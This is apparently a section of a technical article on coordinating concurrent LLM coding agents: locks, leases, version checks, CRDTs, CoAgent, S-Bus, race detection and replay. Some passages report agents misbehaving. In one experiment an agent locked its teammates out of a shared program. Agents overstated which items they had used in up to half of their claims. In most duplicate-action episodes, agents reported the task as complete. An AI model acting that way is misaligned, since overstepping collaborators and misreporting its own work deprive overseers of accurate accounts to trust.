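Cursor, which makes a code editor, tried locks in early 2026 with a large team of coding agents. Lin writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents coordinated through one shared file, which they had to lock before claiming a task. They held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and some changed the file without locking it. Even when the locks worked, 20 agents did only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that more prompting didn't help.

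The scaffold can take and release locks on the model's behalf, so the model can't forget to do it, but other agents still have to wait. Locks cause much less delay if they cover only a quick step. When Anthropic had several copies of Claude work on one codebase, each claimed a task by writing a small lock file with the task's name. If two claimed the same task, the version-control program Git forced the second to pick another. Each then worked in its own copy of the code and merged its changes, so no agent had to wait while another was reasoning.

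A lease is a lock that expires, so an agent that crashes can't block the others forever. If job lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute, a one-minute lease expires before the job is done in 37% of cases (exp(−1)), and a three-minute lease in 5% (exp(−3)). But a longer lease makes the other agents wait longer after a crash. The scaffold could renew leases automatically, but it might keep renewing one for an agent stuck in a loop. Hall recommends short leases on busy parts of a project, with someone reviewing progress before each renewal.

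### Late writes and repeated requests

An agent may try to save its work without having detected that its lease has expired. Checking the lease first doesn't rule this out, since the lease could expire between the check and the save. A fencing token is a number that the lock service issues with each lease, always higher than the last. It solves the problem by letting the store identify the late write.

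| Time | Event | Highest number the store has seen |
|---|---|---|
| 15:00:00 | Agent A gets a 60-second lease with number 33 and reads the release plan | 33 |
| 15:01:00 | A's lease expires while A is still reasoning | 33 |
| 15:01:05 | Agent B gets a lease with number 34 and reads the plan | 34 |
| 15:01:20 | B saves a new plan | 34 |
| 15:01:30 | A tries to save its own version with number 33, and the store refuses it | 34 |

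The store accepts a write with number *t* only if *t* ≥ *m*, where *m* is the highest number it has seen. It must compare the numbers and write in one atomic step. B should also send its number when it reads. Otherwise, *m* would stay at 33 until B saved, and A could change the plan while B was working from the old version.

If the database in Amazon's October 2025 outage had compared plan numbers as part of each write, it would have refused the slow worker's old address records. An ordinary file system or email service doesn't check such numbers, so an agent that has been replaced can still overwrite files or send messages.

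Retries need a different protection, an idempotency key, because the first request may already have gone through. The key is a unique label for one intended action. A payment service, for example, records the key and makes the payment in one atomic step. If it receives the same key again, it returns the earlier result without paying twice.

The scaffold has to save the key before the first attempt. Otherwise, if it crashes and the model plans the payment again, the retry would have a new key and look like a new payment. Two agents that independently decide to refund the same order would also use different keys, unless the key is derived from something they share, such as the order number. But a key derived from the order number would block a legitimate second refund on the same order.

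An idempotency key doesn't stop an outdated action. If the first request never arrived, the service treats a retry an hour later as new, even if the owner has since withdrawn approval. The service still has to check for approval when it acts.

### Version checks and snapshots

A version check lets agents work without waiting for one another. Each item has a version number, and a write succeeds only if the item still has the version that the writer read. In the notes example, the store would have rejected B's save, and B would have reread the file and added its note below A's warning.

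The cost depends on how much work the agent has to repeat. If relevant changes arrive at random at rate *r*, an attempt of length *w* meets none with probability exp(−*rw*), as before, so the average number of attempts is

1 / exp(−*rw*) = exp(*rw*).

With one change every ten minutes, a one-minute job needs 1.1 attempts on average and a five-minute job needs 1.6. A 30-minute job needs about 20 attempts, or ten hours of work. These figures assume that the agent starts from scratch each time and learns of a conflict only at the end. Yang and colleagues suggest interrupting an agent as soon as a change means its attempt can't succeed. This would save computing time but requires a safe way to stop and resume a model.

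Cursor replaced its locks with version checks. Lin found the checks simpler and more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin blames this on the lack of hierarchy rather than the checks. Cursor later divided the agents into planners and workers.

A version check on the item being written doesn't detect changes to other things the agent read, so it would have missed the faulty canary in Lyu and colleagues' cluster. Optimistic concurrency control is stricter. It keeps an agent's writes private until the end, then checks everything the agent read and restarts the whole job if any of it has changed. This requires a complete list of reads. The coordination system S-Bus reconstructs that list from network traffic, but according to Lyu and colleagues, it missed 74% of the reads in one coding workload. Many writes also can't stay private. For example,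 an agent repairing a live cluster has to apply a change before it can find out whether the change worked.

This method can also slow down agents that read many files. A reviewer that reads 50 files before writing a verdict is more likely to have to start again than an agent that edits one. In a busy system, the reviewer could be the slowest agent to finish, even though it is there as a safeguard.

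A snapshot gives each agent a consistent view of the data as it was at one moment, so the agent never sees half of someone else's change, even while others keep writing. Databases that use snapshots usually refuse one of two concurrent writes to the same item, but they still allow write skew, as with the two backup servers.

Snapshots make the problem of outdated permissions worse, since an agent that reads everything from a ten-minute-old snapshot won't see a revocation from five minutes ago. Permission records should therefore stay outside the snapshot. Yang and colleagues also point out that nobody has a clear definition of a "version" for many of the environments agents work in. Keeping old versions of a running cluster is harder than keeping old versions of a database row.

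### Separate copies merged later

Programmers have long avoided overwriting each other's work by using separate branches and merging them. With Git, each agent can have its own worktree, a folder that contains one branch of the project. Agents can then work without waiting for each other, and the merge is a natural point to test or review their changes.

CAID, a 2026 system by Geng and Neubig, combines isolated worktrees with checks at the merge. Yang and colleagues report that it scored 63.3%, compared with 55.5% for a team in a shared workspace and 57.2% for a single agent. Without isolation, adding agents did not improve the score and may have lowered it slightly.

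The largest example is the 1,000-agent team that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Martin, each agent had its own Git branch and submitted its proofs to the main branch, where a grader checked them. An earlier version of the project, in September 2026, kept each statement and its proof in a separate file that compiled on its own, so agents rarely needed to edit the same file. Proofs suit this approach unusually well because a computer can check each one, and a correct proof stays correct whatever the other agents do.

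Most software is harder to merge. Git detects when two agents change the same lines, but it doesn't check whether the combined program works. If one agent renames a function and another adds a call to the old name, Git will merge both changes and the program will break. Lyu and colleagues add that a model reviewing merged code usually can't reconstruct why each agent made its changes. Hall recommends testing the combined program and, when two changes conflict, finding out what each agent was trying to protect before choosing between them.

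Branches separate only the files in them, so agents with separate copies of the code may still share a test database or a cloud account. One agent's tests can then delete data another is using. Hall suggests giving each agent its own database and limited credentials, or letting only one agent at a time write to any resource they must share.

The merge can become a bottleneck. Cursor at first had an integrator agent review and merge all changes, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Requiring every change to be free of errors also slowed the team, because one small mistake could stop everyone and many agents would then try to fix it at once. Lin eventually accepted a small, steady error rate and proposed a separate release branch, where an agent would regularly clean up the code.

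Cursor later replaced Git with its own version-control system as part of a broader redesign. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) compares the old and new systems on the same task, writing a database program from its documentation. With one model, the old system produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor stopped it at about two hours. A single file, which 1,173 agents had worked on, had 7,771 of them. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours.

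Most of that improvement came from making fewer changes. The old team submitted 68,000 changes in two hours, about 70 times the new team's pace, and had roughly one conflict per change. At a steady pace, the new team would have submitted about 1,900 changes in four hours, with at most one conflict for every two changes. It also achieved more, passing 80% of the tests after four hours and eventually all of them, while Cursor had to stop the old team. Cursor also changed the planning and reviewing at the same time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the version-control system.

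### Data that merges automatically

Some kinds of data can be merged without a person or a model deciding anything. They are known as conflict-free replicated data types, or CRDTs. Each agent changes its own copy, and a fixed rule combines the copies. If ⊔ stands for merging, the rule must satisfy

*a* ⊔ *b* = *b* ⊔ *a*, (*a* ⊔ *b*) ⊔ *c* = *a* ⊔ (*b* ⊔ *c*) and *a* ⊔ *a* = *a*.

The order of merging then makes no difference, and merging the same copy twice does no harm. Combining two lists of tags into one without duplicates works this way. More elaborate versions handle shared text, and everyone who has received the same edits sees the same document.

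Automatic merging doesn't necessarily produce a sensible document. *The Multi-Agent Coordination Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises tests of CodeCRDT, which lets agents edit code in a workspace that merges automatically. No edits clashed as text, but in preliminary measurements 5–10% of cases had conflicts in meaning, rising to 80% on complex tasks. For example, two agents might declare the same variable or assume different types for it. The tests used Claude Sonnet 3.5, so current models may do better.

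Nor can a CRDT enforce a rule that involves several items, such as keeping at least one backup server on.

If one administrator removes an agent from a permission list while another adds it again on a separate copy, the merging rule has to favour one of the changes. Many CRDT designs favour the addition, so that no one's contribution disappears. This works well for a shopping list, but it can cancel the revocation of an agent's permissions.

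### Records that only grow

The CALM theorem gives a general answer to the question of when agents can do without coordination. The letters stand for "consistency as logical monotonicity". Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*, applies it to language-model agents. A question *Q* is monotonic if new information can add to the answer but never take anything away. In symbols, whenever a set of records *S* is contained in a larger set *T*,

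*Q*(*S*) ⊆ *Q*(*T*).

According to the theorem, a distributed program can give consistent results without coordination exactly when it is monotonic. Suppose agents add the bugs they find to a shared log. "Which login page bugs are in the log?" is a monotonic question. An agent that has seen only part of the log may give an incomplete list, but nothing it reads later will remove a bug from that list. "Is the login page free of reported bugs?" is not monotonic, because one more entry can change the answer from yes to no.

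Meiklejohn's example is a study by Ou and colleagues in which agents planned trips using a notebook that they could only add to. Agents with the notebook and another agent directing the discussion succeeded on 25% of tasks, compared with 7.5% for a single agent. Meiklejohn argues that the notebook needed no locks because no agent could retract an entry. The study didn't test that explanation, since it didn't compare this notebook with one that agents could edit.

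Corrections and revocations fall outside the theorem's safe cases. Recording them in a log that only grows doesn't change this, because the log can grow while the answer shrinks. The agents that currently have access are

granted \ revoked,

meaning everyone in the first set who isn't in the second. Each new revocation removes someone from the result. To confirm that an agent still has access, a service must know that it has seen every revocation up to some moment, and that requires coordination. Google's consistency tokens provide one form of it.

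The same reasoning makes it easier to stop safely than to continue safely. If a revocation can't be undone, a service that receives it can refuse the agent immediately without checking elsewhere. But a service that hasn't received one can't safely let the agent continue on that basis alone, because a revocation may already have been issued.

The Fermat project had both kinds of record. Completed proofs only accumulate, so agents can share them freely. Claiming a task is not monotonic, because an agent can claim it only if no other agent has, so claims should go through a database transaction.

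### Letting agents repair their own work

Lyu and colleagues argue that older methods block or restart a conventional program because it can't judge whether a change matters to it. A language model often can. Their system, CoAgent, therefore lets agents keep working and notifies them of changes that might affect them. It works as follows:

1. **Fix an order.** Before the agents start, CoAgent gives each one a place in a serial order. They all run at the same time, but the final result has to match what they would have produced one after another in that order.
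2. **Track every tool call.** Each tool declares which items it reads and writes, and all calls pass through CoAgent.
3. **Filter reads.** An agent sees writes by agents before it in the order, but not by those after it. To provide this view, CoAgent keeps old copies of files and old results of queries. If it can't do either, it temporarily undoes the later agents' writes.
4. **Apply writes immediately.** If an earlier agent writes to something that a later agent has already changed, CoAgent undoes the later change, applies the earlier one and then reapplies the later one. If the later write would have replaced the whole value anyway, CoAgent leaves it in place and only records the earlier one.
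5. **Notify affected agents.** When an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has read, CoAgent adds the new value to the later agent's prompt before its next step. That agent decides whether its plan is affected and repairs only the parts that are.
6. **Prepare to undo.** Before each write, the tool saves what it would need to reverse it. For example, it copies a database before deleting it. Emails, payments and other irreversible actions wait until every earlier agent has finished.

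The run is complete when all agents have finished and dealt with their notices.

The fixed order stops agents from endlessly reacting to one another. Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 8. Agent 1 must set *x* to half of *y*, and agent 2 must set *y* to half of *x*. If each were notified of the other's changes, they would keep halving the numbers forever. CoAgent sends notices only from earlier agents to later ones. Agent 1 sets *x* to 4 and never sees agent 2's changes. Agent 2 may at first set *y* to 4, but after a notice about *x* it changes *y* to 2 and stops. The final values are the same as if agent 1 had run first and then agent 2.

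### How CoAgent performed

Lyu and colleagues tested five ways of running two agents on ten pairs of conflicting tasks, half of them office work and half repairs to a server cluster. They ran each method ten times on each pair. The agents used DeepSeek v4 flash, an inexpensive model.

| Method | Speed compared with one at a time | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | Only 13% of trials ended acceptably |
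| Locks | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Version checks with a full restart | 0.93 times | 0.95 restarts per trial, and 1.83 times the tokens |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | An agent misjudged a notice in 5% of trials |

The deadlocks happened because both agents read a lot of data at the start. Each took a shared lock on everything it read, which stopped the other from writing to it. When both tried to write, neither could continue, so the software had to undo one agent's work and restart it.

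In the canary case, running the agents one after the other took 50.2 seconds, locking took 53.1, version checks took 63.7, and CoAgent took 32.8. When notified that the original service had a new image, the agent that had built the canary changed one setting and kept the rest of its work. Across the ten pairs, CoAgent used about 15% more tokens on average than running the agents one after the other.

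These tests favour CoAgent somewhat, because locks and version checks would add less overhead if conflicts were rarer. The system using version checks also restarted the whole job after any conflict, and one that repeated only the affected steps might have come closer to CoAgent's speed.

CoAgent guarantees a serial result only if the agent judges each notice correctly. In five of the 100 trials, the agent received the notice but misjudged whether it was relevant. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. Longer jobs may involve many conflicts, and if each carried an independent 5% risk, a job with ten conflicts would have a 40% chance of at least one mistake. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better. Santos-Grueiro's tests with notices about lost approvals support this, since commercial models almost always followed the notices while small open models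 often didn't.

The guarantee also requires every tool to declare its reads and writes correctly. Unrestricted shell commands don't do this, so a separate agent writes suitable tools on request. Over 71 cluster-repair tasks, it built 25 tools, 12 of which could change the cluster, and it found a way to undo each of those 12. Agents with these tools solved 63 tasks, compared with 45 for agents with an ordinary shell. Lyu and colleagues think the list of tools helped by showing agents what to check, so this result is evidence for better tools rather than better coordination.

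Undoing a write can come too late to prevent disclosure, because CoAgent filters only what its own agents read, and a person looking at the live system can read a note before CoAgent removes it. CoAgent's order is also fixed at launch, so there is no obvious place in it for a permission change that an administrator makes halfway through. If CoAgent treated a revocation as a later write, the agents wouldn't see it. Permission checks therefore have to stay outside the protocol and use current records, and whether a revocation applies shouldn't depend on a model's judgement.

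### Whether simpler remedies are enough

Some developers expect better models to resolve conflicts without special software. Anthropic's August 2026 study, in which teams of agents built a game, gives this view some support. Agents based on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Agents based on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work, but largely because they avoided editing their teammates' files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes. Cursor also found that its worker agents could handle merge conflicts themselves.

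Yang and colleagues reply that conflicts become almost certain as a team grows, however good the model is. Ten agents form 45 pairs that could conflict, and 1,000 agents form 499,500. They add that nobody can audit coordination that exists only in a model's weights. Git also alerts agents to overlapping edits, which matters because a better model may be more skilled at repairing conflicts it can see, but it can't respond to a change that nothing reveals.

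More capable models don't necessarily show restraint either. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents had incompatible instructions for rewriting the same program. Almost all runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, but in some of them one agent locked the others out before the truce.

Others think ordinary databases and version control are sufficient. Yang and colleagues object that locks held during long reasoning block other agents, and that restarting an agent wastes expensive work. Lyu and colleagues' measurements support this objection. But the Fermat project coordinated 1,000 agents with a standard database and Git, apparently without needing anything new. Martin chose a database partly because Claude could already use one. The agents reasoned outside the database and used transactions only for short steps such as claiming a task. Ordinary tools seem to work well when developers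 can divide a job this way and check each result automatically, but poorly when one long decision depends on many things that may change.

The third position is that copies can disagree temporarily as long as they agree in the end. Lin's experience supports this for code, where tolerating brief errors made the team faster. Yang and colleagues answer that copies can agree on a result that breaks the application's rules, and that agents need to know what they can rely on while they work. How much a temporary disagreement matters depends on what happens before the copies agree. A team can test and repair code before releasing it, but a payment made on a withdrawn approval may already have left the account.

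## Detecting and reproducing timing failures

Some races will get past any of these methods, and they are hard to recognise even after they have done damage. Developers usually investigate a fault by running the task again, but this tends to make a race disappear. If they rerun one agent alone, it succeeds because nothing changes while it reasons. If they rerun the whole team, the timing changes, so the steps probably interleave differently. *REINS* (2026) describes the same difficulty in ordinary programs, where a bug may appear only under particular interleavings. According to *Chronicle* (2026), agents are even harder to rerun faithfully, because a model's output varies even at its most predictable setting, outside data has changed since the first run, and retries alter how many times a step runs.

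If a race affects a fraction *p* of runs, the chance that it appears in none of *n* reruns is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a race that affects 1% of runs, a developer needs 299 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At ten minutes per run, that takes about 50 hours.

The transcripts may not help either. In the notes-file example, A's transcript shows it saved a warning, B's shows it saved a note, and C's shows it read the file and ran the clean-up script. Someone who sees the deleted customer records and C's transcript will probably conclude that C was careless. An AI agent investigating the fault can have the same problem. In *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026), the investigating agent could read all 406,000 lines of code, but only the state of the running system recorded which interleaving had occurred. The agent's wrong explanations were consistent with the evidence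 it could see.

### What a record has to contain

Three kinds of information usually settle whether a race was involved.

| Question | What the record must contain | What the fault looks like otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent rely on? | The version of each item it received | A reasoning mistake |
| What had changed by the time it acted? | The point at which each write took effect, in the store's own order | A note that nobody ever wrote |
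| Was the action allowed? | The version of the permission record that the service checked | Disobedience, or a valid action |

If everything the agent read was still current and its permission was still valid when its write took effect, the investigator can turn to the model's reasoning. If something had changed, there was a race, but the investigator still has to find out whether the change mattered.

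A log needs more than the time at which the agent sent a write, because the write may have waited in a queue. The version of each item the model was shown should also be recorded, by the software that delivered the item rather than by the model. When Zheng and colleagues asked models to state the version they had just been shown, Phi-4-mini gave a different number in 43.7% of its proposals, while the Qwen and Gemma models copied the number correctly.

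### Which event came first

An investigator who compares logs from several machines also needs to know the order of events. In 1978, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined an order that doesn't depend on clocks. Event *a* happened before event *b*, written *a* → *b*, if at least one of these is true:

- Both occurred in the same process, and *a* came first.
- *a* is the sending of a message, and *b* is its receipt.
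- A chain of such steps leads from *a* to *b*.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. Suppose a permission service withdraws an agent's access and sends notices to a mail server and a file server (event *R*). The mail server receives its notice (event *M*). The file server opens a document for the agent before its own notice arrives (event *F*). Then *R* happened before *M*, but *F* is concurrent with both.

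The permission service's log gives 11:00:03 for *R*, and the file server's log gives 11:00:05 for *F*, so the logs place the agent's access to the document two seconds after its permission was revoked. But if the file server's clock is four seconds fast, the server opened the document at 11:00:01, when the agent still had permission. If every clock is within ε of the true time, two timestamps establish an order only when they differ by more than 2ε. To establish the order here, both clocks would have to be accurate to within less than a second.

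Even without reliable clocks, the investigator can tell that the withdrawal couldn't have affected what the file server did. This points to a slow notice rather than a faulty permission check.

Software can record this order with vector clocks. Each process keeps a list of counters, one for every process, and raises its own counter at each event. It attaches the list to every message it sends. On receiving a message, it first takes the higher value for each counter. With the counters in the order permission service, mail server, file server, the example gives

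*R* = (1, 0, 0), *M* = (1, 1, 0), *F* = (0, 0, 1).

One event happened before another if and only if none of its counters is higher and at least one is lower. That holds for *R* and *M*. But *R* and *F* each have a counter higher than the other's, so they are concurrent.

*Efficient Dynamic Algorithms to Predict Short Races* (2026) explains that race detectors for ordinary programs look for two conflicting operations, such as a read and a write of the same item, where neither happened before the other. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) applies vector clocks to agents by attaching one to every message between them. Version numbers may be enough for a single shared file. *Token Coherence* (2026) notes that they can order the writes to one item, but that several interdependent items may need full vector clocks. Neither version numbers nor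 vector clocks can record an influence that leaves no trace in the system, such as a request made in person.

A single log can show the order of events within one agent. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from Meta in which each log entry has a position as well as a clock time. Changes to the safety policy go into the same log as the agent's actions, so an investigator can see which policy was in force at each step. But each agent has its own log, and positions in different logs can't be compared directly.

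### Reconstructing what agents read

*S-Bus*, a May 2026 paper by Khan, describes a server that automatically records what agents read. Khan defines a structural race condition as a case where two agents read the same version of an item and both commit changes based on it, without rereading the item after the first commit. Such a race can be identified from the record alone, without judging the outcome. An earlier draft defined races by their bad outcomes, but reviewers objected that there was no agreed test for a bad outcome.

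The server also checks for stale reads across items. In Khan's example, two agents read a description of a database, one to write a migration and the other to write tests. A third agent then switches the project to a different database program. The first two agents save their work in separate files, so nothing is overwritten, but the migration and the tests are both for the wrong database.

Agents fetch shared items from the server over HTTP. Before replying to each request, the server records the agent, the item and its version, so agents don't need to declare what they read. When an agent tries to save something, the server refuses the write if any version recorded for that agent is out of date. The server does the check and the write in one atomic step.

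*S-Bus* reports no corruptions in 884,110 attempts to commit a change across Khan's server and two established databases, PostgreSQL and Redis. A corruption means that the store accepted a write even though the agent's list contained an outdated version. The real test is the 427,308 attempts that involved a conflict, all of which the stores refused. From these, the corruption rate during conflicts is below about one in 142,000, with 95% confidence. All three stores did equally well, so the result supports version checks in general more than Khan's server.

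The guarantee covers only reads that the server can observe. In one coding workload, agents fetched only 26.1% of the items they referred to in the same step. For the rest, they relied on text already in their conversation. This probably explains why Lyu and colleagues report that the system misses 74% of reads. That figure overstates the problem because the server also keeps a record of earlier fetches, and its list for the whole session contained 99.8% of the items that agents said they had used.

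But agents' own accounts of what they used are unreliable. Khan had agents list the items behind each change, then checked 400 of these claims. A model judge found 32% of the reported uses false, and a human annotator found 49% false. The two agreed on 90 of the 93 cases that both considered clear. These results don't support Khan's conclusion that the server's true coverage is below 70%. Even if half of the claims were false, the 0.2% of claimed items missing from the server's list could be at most about 0.4% of the claimed items that were really used. Items that agents used but didn't report are a bigger concern, and these figures can't measure them.

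The server can't observe what an agent learns from a colleague's message, another system or a copy of the data in its instructions. In one experiment, Khan gave an agent an old copy of the shared text but had it commit with the current version number, so the server had no basis for rejecting the commit. In another, Khan tried to repair the record by fetching the latest version whenever an agent mentioned an item. This failed because the model didn't redo its work, so the record showed the new version while the text still depended on the old one.

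A structural race doesn't necessarily damage the outcome. When four agents planned data pipelines without the check, 590 of 639 commits relied on an outdated version of another agent's part. Khan didn't measure whether this made the designs worse. In a separate test where each agent had its own file, a model judge rated all 600 results coherent, with or without the check.

When four agents all wrote to one item, the judge found contradictions in all 90 results with the version check, compared with 77 of 90 without it. A plausible explanation is that retrying let more agents add contributions that disagreed. Nobody has checked this judge's ratings against a person's. A version check prevents silent overwriting, but the agents still have to settle their disagreement.

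### Log entries before and after an action

Even a detailed log may not show whether an action happened. Suppose a scaffold pays an invoice and crashes at about the same moment.

| When the scaffold writes to its log | What the log may contain after the crash | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Only before paying | An intention to pay | Whether the payment went out |
| Only after paying | Nothing | Whether the scaffold paid, or never got that far |
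| Before and after | An intention with no result | Whether the payment went out |

Logging an action only after it finishes is the most dangerous option, because an interrupted action leaves no entry to prompt anyone to check it. If the agent logs only before acting, every past action is in doubt, because the log doesn't show whether it finished. With both entries, only actions that have a first entry but no second need checking.

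Balakrishnan and colleagues' agents record each intended action before carrying it out. After a crash, the software records that it restarted rather than automatically repeating an unfinished action. The model then proposes steps to inspect the situation, and these steps go through the usual safety checks. *L3M* (2026) describes another system that records actions before starting them. The paper notes that an action and the record of its result are still separate operations, so a crash between them leaves a call that someone has to reconcile.

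More logging by the agent's own software can't show whether a service made a change when its reply was lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 workflows in which this happened. Agents that simply retried duplicated the change in 53.3% of trials, and agents with a local journal of their calls duplicated it in 51.7%.

Asking the service whether a request took effect is better, but it doesn't always work. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, considers a timed-out request that may be lost or still on its way. Every query returns the same answer in both cases until the delayed request takes effect. An agent that always finishes the job after a lost request must eventually resend it, which creates a duplicate if the original was only slow. Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay.

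In Li's tests, the strongest models repeated an action in only 0.5% of episodes when just the reply had been lost, because they checked first. When the request was still in transit, they duplicated it in 56% of episodes. Allowing an idempotency key on every write cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that the task was complete, so its final message is poor evidence of what happened. An investigator needs the service's own list of completed actions. A successful outcome also doesn't show that a retry was justified. *RetryBench* (2026) separates retries that the evidence justified from those that merely turned out well. Assuming the worst is risky too, and *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) warns against refunding a payment before finding out whether it went through.

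### Checking recorded histories

Software can search a complete record for known faults. Khan wrote detectors for the four main anomalies and proved that each detector reports its anomaly exactly when the recorded history meets that anomaly's formal definition. The proof covers only the recorded history, so a detector can give a wrong result if a read is missing from the record.

Lyu and colleagues test whether any serial order could have produced the final state. Two agents have two possible orders, but ten have 3,628,800. Database researchers avoid trying them all by drawing an arrow from one task to another whenever the first must come earlier. If the arrows form a loop, no serial order fits. The canary case has such a loop because each agent read something before the other changed it. The arrow from A to B can be drawn only if the record shows that A made a list of services, not just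 which services were on it.

### Forcing an order in tests

A tester can also choose the order of events instead of waiting for a failure to happen by chance. If two agents each read a file and then save it, there are six possible orders, and four of them lose an update. A test can run all six. Two agents with ten steps each have 184,756 possible orders, though many are equivalent because most steps don't touch shared data. *REINS* explains that tools for ordinary programs either work through the orders systematically or sample them at random, and it adds a language-model agent to choose promising ones.

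Zheng and colleagues found that a separate recheck before each write looked almost perfect against random changes but failed when a change was forced between the recheck and the write. Forced changes are therefore better for finding out whether a defence works, while random changes are better for estimating how often it fails under a particular load.

Once developers have a test that reliably triggers a race, they can keep the test to make sure the race doesn't return. Khan used a regression test from deer-flow, an agent application by ByteDance, to reproduce a lost update described in an open issue.

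Model checking explores every state that a simplified model of the system can reach. For Khan's server, a model with three agents had 20.8 million states, and none broke the rules. A model of the version that runs on several machines showed that if the main machine fails within about 5 milliseconds of a read, its replacement may have no record of that read. These results apply to the models, and the actual program may differ from them.

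### Replaying a recorded run

Replay uses the recorded model responses and tool results instead of asking for new ones. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats the model's response as something to record because hosted models can't be relied on to repeat it. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) gives four conditions for replaying a team of agents:

- The task, starting state, code and settings are the same.
- The surrounding software always does the same thing with the same inputs.
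- The record includes every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run.
- Before using a recorded result, the replay software confirms that it belongs to the current request.

This reproduces the logical order of events but not their exact timing, so a race inside a component recorded as a single step could disappear from the replay. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes between matching the printed output, matching the changes to a database and matching the hidden state that later steps need. A replay can meet one of these standards and fail another.

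*Chronicle* replayed six recorded failures 20 times each, with identical results and no calls to a model. A developer can also run new code for one part of a recorded run and replay the rest from the record, for example to test whether an added check would have blocked a bad action.

But once a fix changes what the model reads, the model's recorded response no longer applies. To find out whether an up-to-date value would have changed the decision, the developer has to call the model again, preferably several times. Khan reran the reviewer and the editor to test this.

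### Benchmarks that vary contention

A few experiments vary how much agents compete for the same data. In *S-Bus*, between 4 and 64 agents tried to write to one item. The server refused 68% of attempts with four agents and 87% with 16. With 64, the refusal rate fell to 75% because the queue at the server spread out the attempts. If each attempt fails independently with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − *q*ᵏ. At an 87% refusal rate, an agent needs 22 attempts for a 95% chance of success, which is impractical if it reasons for a minute before each one.

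Zheng and colleagues varied the number of competing programs from one to 16, each making 20 changes a second. Their simulated agents paused for only 0.05 or 0.3 seconds before acting, much less time than a model usually takes to reason. The benchmarks by Li and by Sah and colleagues vary the type of fault instead of the amount of competition. Yang and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks for teams of agents largely ignore concurrency.

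None of these benchmarks measures how often races occur in deployed systems, and no other published measurement seems to exist. *S-Bus* cites Cemri and colleagues for the claim that consistency errors cause 23–31% of failures in one popular framework, but their taxonomy has no such category. In a paper a month later, Khan calls finding examples in production records an open research question. Companies whose stores use version checks could measure part of the frequency by counting refused writes, but stores without such checks accept outdated writes and so have no refusals to count.
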